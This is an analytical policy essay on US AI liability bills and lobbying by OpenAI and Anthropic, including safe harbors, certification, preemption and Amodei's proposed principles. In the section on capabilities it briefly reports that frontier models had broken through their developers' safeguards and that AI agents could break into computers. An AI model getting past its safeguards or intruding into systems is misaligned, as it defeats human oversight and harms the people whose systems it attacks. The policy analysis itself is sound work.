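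Anthropic opposed the bill as a "get-out-of-jail-free card" and supported SB 3261 instead. SB 3261 would require developers to publish a plan for public safety and child protection. It would also create a system for reporting incidents that could kill or seriously injure 50 or more people. As Munis describes it, developers would get no shield in exchange, and they would be liable if a model caused a child's death, injury or severe emotional distress.

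The liability for harm to children would have cost Anthropic less than OpenAI, because Anthropic's chatbot is for adults only. Anthropic was supporting both open liability for catastrophes, which it would face along with OpenAI, and extra liability that would fall mostly on its rivals.

Experts told Munis in April that SB 3444 was unlikely to pass. In July the governor signed a different bill, SB 315, which requires annual audits of frontier developers. An annual audit demands more of a developer than publishing a plan, because someone outside the company has to check what the company does.

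### Certification in exchange for protection

A published plan is cheap partly because the company writes it. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who later worked on AI in the Trump White House, proposed a more demanding exchange in early 2025. It would work in four steps:

1. The government licenses private organizations to set safety standards for frontier developers and check that they follow them.
2. A developer may choose to be certified by one of these organizations.
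3. While it remains certified, people cannot bring tort claims against it over customers' misuse of its models.
4. If a private organization does its job badly, the government can revoke its license, and the developers it certified lose their protection.

The last step is meant to stop certifiers from competing to be lenient. A developer that picks a lax certifier risks losing its own protection because of the certifier's failures with other customers. This works only if the government is willing to revoke a license. Officials might hesitate if one organization had certified all the leading developers, because revoking its license would expose them all to lawsuits at once.

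Ball's exchange also gives a company little reason to join unless it already fears lawsuits over misuse, and victims may find those lawsuits hard to win. If victims won only one in ten, protection would be worth $0.1 billion to the $50 billion company, so it would refuse certification costing $0.3 billion. To get companies to join, a legislature would have to strengthen liability first or make certification compulsory.

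Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813 proposed a version of this idea in California in 2025. As introduced, it would have let certified developers use their certification as a defense in lawsuits for personal injury and property damage. The original text shows what the bill's supporters wanted, but it is a poor guide to the final law because the legislature rewrote the bill before the governor signed it in September 2026.

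In Congress, Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, has proposed a safe harbor based on a federal standard. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would define the best safety practices for each category of risk and identify the models that meet them. Developers of those models would be protected from liability under state law for that category. A developer with excellent safeguards against biological weapons but poor security against hackers could therefore be protected from liability for the first risk and still be sued over the second.

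Liccardo's reasoning is close to the lobbying argument. He describes the developers' basic motives as "crushing their competitors and avoiding liability", and he wants companies that meet the standard to gain an advantage over less safe rivals. Since nearly all tort law is state law, the protection would be very broad within each category. As with any safe harbor, CAISI would have to keep raising the standard to keep companies improving.

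OpenAI came close to asking for such an exchange in March 2025. In its advice to the White House on AI policy, it suggested that companies that voluntarily cooperated with the federal government should get relief from state rules on frontier models and some protection from liability. But a company can cooperate with an agency without meeting any particular standard, so the condition was much weaker than certification.

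### What federal preemption would remove

In 2025 Congress considered barring states from regulating AI for years without passing federal rules to replace theirs. Amodei campaigned against the proposal, and that July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from a budget bill. In December President Trump ordered the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that the order also denied some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" AI laws. An executive order cannot remove a company's liability under state law, so developers who want that protection need a statute.

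The leading House bill, the FRONTIER Act, comes from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. It would stop states from imposing new obligations on developers in three areas: risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. It would not affect generally applicable law, such as the negligence law behind a suit over a cyberattack. States therefore could not add their own audit rules for AI developers, but their juries could probably still find developers liable for negligence. A state that passed the ARCH Act might also be able to keep it, because strict liability falls outside the three areas.

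In November Trahan published a version in which the federal rules would be a minimum. If Congress required one audit a year, a state could still require two. Under that version, the leading bill would give companies some consistency, but complying with one set of rules might not be enough everywhere.

The industry wants more than that. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Matt Schruers, who leads the Computer and Communications Industry Association, told a panel in December 2026 that the aim was a single national standard. He gave examples of conflicting regulations, such as laws that require a company to check users' ages while restricting the personal data it could use to do so. He also warned that differing rules could be especially costly for small companies. Solving these problems with state regulators would not reduce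 what a company owed after a catastrophe.

Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have negotiated over a bill that could affect liability more directly. In *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, Stan (2026) relays a Reuters report that the bill would give developers a duty of care, requiring them to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of an unsafe model, and the developer could challenge the decision in court. The bill would also override state AI laws. The senators had not published a text by mid-September.

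The effect on victims would depend on details that the report does not give. If victims could still sue under state tort law, the federal duty would help them counter the argument, which OpenAI makes in the Florida shooting case, that a developer owes strangers no duty of care. If the bill displaced tort law and let only the government enforce the federal duty, a company could breach that duty and cause a disaster without owing the victims any compensation.

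OpenAI published its own federal framework on June 2, 2026, the same week its chief executive met congressional leaders. According to *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), the framework would make evaluations of frontier models mandatory but would not let the results block a release. Mandatory evaluation was still a more substantial safety duty than the published plan in SB 3444, the bill OpenAI had been supporting less than two months earlier.

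### Anthropic's draft bill and Amodei's essay

Anthropic also published a federal framework in June. Under it, the government would test models for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons and could block or deter dangerous releases, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Companies that broke the rules would pay penalties linked to their worldwide revenue, which would rise with repeated violations. State rules would stay in place unless Congress passed something at least as rigorous, according to Quartz (2026).

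This is a change from 2024, when Anthropic asked California to cut back pre-harm enforcement. Penalties also give judgment-proof companies a reason to take care, because these companies can pay a fine for breaking a rule while they are still in business.

The draft bill that Anthropic took to Congress in October would give the government the power to block a model (Deccan Chronicle, *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers*, 2026, reprinted from Bloomberg). It was weaker than the proposal in the essay that Amodei published on November 30, which would let the government act much sooner.

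| | October draft bill | November essay |
|---|---|---|
| Risk that allows the government to block a model | An imminent risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or doing more than $1 billion of damage | An unacceptable risk to the public, or capabilities above a set threshold without the required safeguards |
| What it could block | Release | Release, internal use and training |
| State laws | Overrides some of them | Leaves states free to go further in most areas |

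The word "imminent" severely limits the October draft. A model that could help design a virus might be dangerous for years without anyone being able to show that an attack was imminent. A capability threshold avoids that problem because the regulator has to show only what the model can do and which safeguards it lacks.

Charlie Bullock, senior policy director at LawAI, called the November essay "very good" but thinks Anthropic should be judged on its lobbying. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that, by his count, the October draft was the only federal bill the company had supported. He predicts that Anthropic will keep opposing strong legislation in practice. The draft bill should count for more than the essay, as it would in other industries. But Anthropic's positions on SB 1047 and SB 3261 also count, and on both bills it was more favorable to regulation than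 OpenAI was.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) sets out five principles for legislation: risk assessments, mandatory testing, evaluators with roughly the access of employees, a limit on using new models to build their successors, and a power to hold back models whose safeguards have fallen behind. Amodei also wants companies to pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, and writes that "Simply complying with AI legislation should not protect AI companies from liability" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). InfoCom's Greek report on the essay, *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), likewise describes the new rules as adding to existing tort liability.

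Amodei is rejecting both immunity and a safe harbor. He is also siding with negligence over strict liability.

Amodei adds that responsibility should be "apportioned based on fault". Suppose a criminal uses a model to do $100 billion of damage, and a jury finds the criminal 80% at fault and the careless developer 20%. If each pays only its own share, the developer owes $20 billion and the victims are unlikely to collect the rest. Under the ARCH Act, the developer would owe the full $100 billion. State laws differ on whether a defendant can owe more than its own share, and Amodei may have meant only that companies should not pay for one another's mistakes.

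These details affect how much a safe harbor is worth. Suppose a company can pay any award, the chance of such a disaster is 2%, and victims can prove fault one time in four. The company's expected liability is $0.5 billion if it must pay for all the damage and $0.1 billion if it pays for only a fifth. In the second case, a safe harbor costing $0.3 billion would not be worth it. If Anthropic expects courts to make it pay for only a small share of the damage, Amodei gave up little by declining a safe harbor.

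Rules that grant no formal protection could also help Anthropic in court, because complying with them counts as evidence of reasonable care. For example, a jury might be impressed that government testers had approved a model.

The main proposals range from near-immunity to open liability.

| Proposal | What the developer must do | Protection it gets |
|---|---|---|
| SB 3444 | Publish a safety plan | No liability for a catastrophe unless it was reckless or acted intentionally |
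| RISE Act | Publish documents about the model | No liability for professionals' use unless it was reckless or worse |
| SB 813, as introduced | Earn a private body's certification | A defense against injury and property claims |
| Liccardo's bill | Meet federal best practices for a category of risk | No state-law liability for that category |
| Amodei's principles | Pass government tests, admit evaluators and accept limits on training | None |

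OpenAI supported the proposal in the first row, and Anthropic's chief executive wrote the one in the last row. The true safe harbors in the rows between came from a policy analyst and from legislators who thought companies should want them.

### How far liability explains these positions

Fear of lawsuits is the best explanation for OpenAI's support of SB 3444, because a liability shield is of little use to a company that does not expect to be sued. The lawsuits it already faced cannot have been the direct reason, since each concerns far fewer than 100 deaths and the bill would not have covered any of them. OpenAI must have been thinking about larger future disasters, and perhaps had a better idea of what juries might do. Like the gun makers, it asked for protection that required almost nothing of it in return.

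Liability explains Anthropic's position less well. The company has had little part in the chatbot litigation and no one has sued it over a catastrophe, yet it has supported stricter rules than OpenAI, which has been sued far more often. If exposure to lawsuits led developers to support regulation, one would expect OpenAI to support the stricter rules.

The timing also gives the liability explanation little support. The threat of injury suits became serious between October 2024 and May 2025. Both companies proposed mandatory federal evaluations in June 2026, more than a year later. Nothing that happened in between made it clearly easier for victims of a catastrophe to win damages.

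The models' capabilities did change a good deal. In his June essay, Amodei cited the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos Preview as a reason to go beyond transparency rules. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave the speed of AI progress since the summer as its first reason for slowing down. By then, models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had all broken through their developers' safeguards. *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules* (Grande, 2026) reports that on November 30 the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI again called for tighter rules, pointing to models their companies had held back.

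These events explain the timing better than the lawsuits do, at least from the summer onward. They cannot explain the June proposals on their own, since most of the incidents became public later. They are also partly connected to liability, because a company can sue if an AI agent breaks into its computers, and the developer can no longer say that nobody could have foreseen it. But if lawsuits had been the main worry, Amodei would probably have asked for some protection from them in the same essay.

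Fear of differing state laws is a strong explanation for what OpenAI and the trade associations want. OpenAI has asked for federal rules since it opposed SB 1047, before any family had sued over a chatbot. This fear explains less about Anthropic, which says it would accept stricter state laws on top of a federal one. The October draft is an exception. Anthropic wanted to override some state laws in October but left most of them alone in November, so its priorities are unclear.

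Critics more often accuse Anthropic of trying to hold back its competitors. HotAir's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile article on a conservative opinion site, points out that Anthropic already does much of what Amodei wants the law to require, so its rivals would bear more of the new costs. It also quotes a critic who says that a sample bill from Anthropic defined frontier models as those trained with 10^25 operations. The largest models are trained with about 10^27, and the California and New York laws start at 10^26. If the critic is right, the bill would have covered models trained with 1% of the computing power used at the frontier, including those of much smaller companies. Amodei replies that the rules Anthropic supports apply entirely or mainly to frontier companies.

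Some of Amodei's proposals would also burden Anthropic. He suggests that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve future ones. Anthropic's own voluntary wait is 14 days, so the law would make it wait four to six times as long. The company has also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. A skeptic could answer that a delay hurts a company less if its competitors must wait too, and Amodei more or less agrees. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports his argument that a single company's defection could put the public at risk. He therefore does not consider voluntary promises such as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence enough.

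A careful company and one that wants to burden its rivals would both ask for rules that bind everyone. The threshold a company proposes for which models the rules cover is better evidence of its motive, because a company worried only about catastrophes gains nothing from regulating models too weak to cause one.

Another possible explanation is political. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, and their leaders have promised to make AI legislation a priority. Amodei may have published his essay four weeks after the midterm elections because he wanted to help write that legislation, but he had already called for binding rules in June. Trump could also veto any bill, so neither company can be sure it will ever have to follow the rules it proposes.

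As a partial test, Bullock has suggested that someone turn the November essay into a strong federal bill and that Anthropic then say publicly whether it supports the bill. The liability argument would be better tested by a bill that combined those rules with strict liability for catastrophes and offered a safe harbor to companies that did more than the rules required. OpenAI and Anthropic would then have to show whether they prefer a demanding standard to the risk of paying for a disaster.
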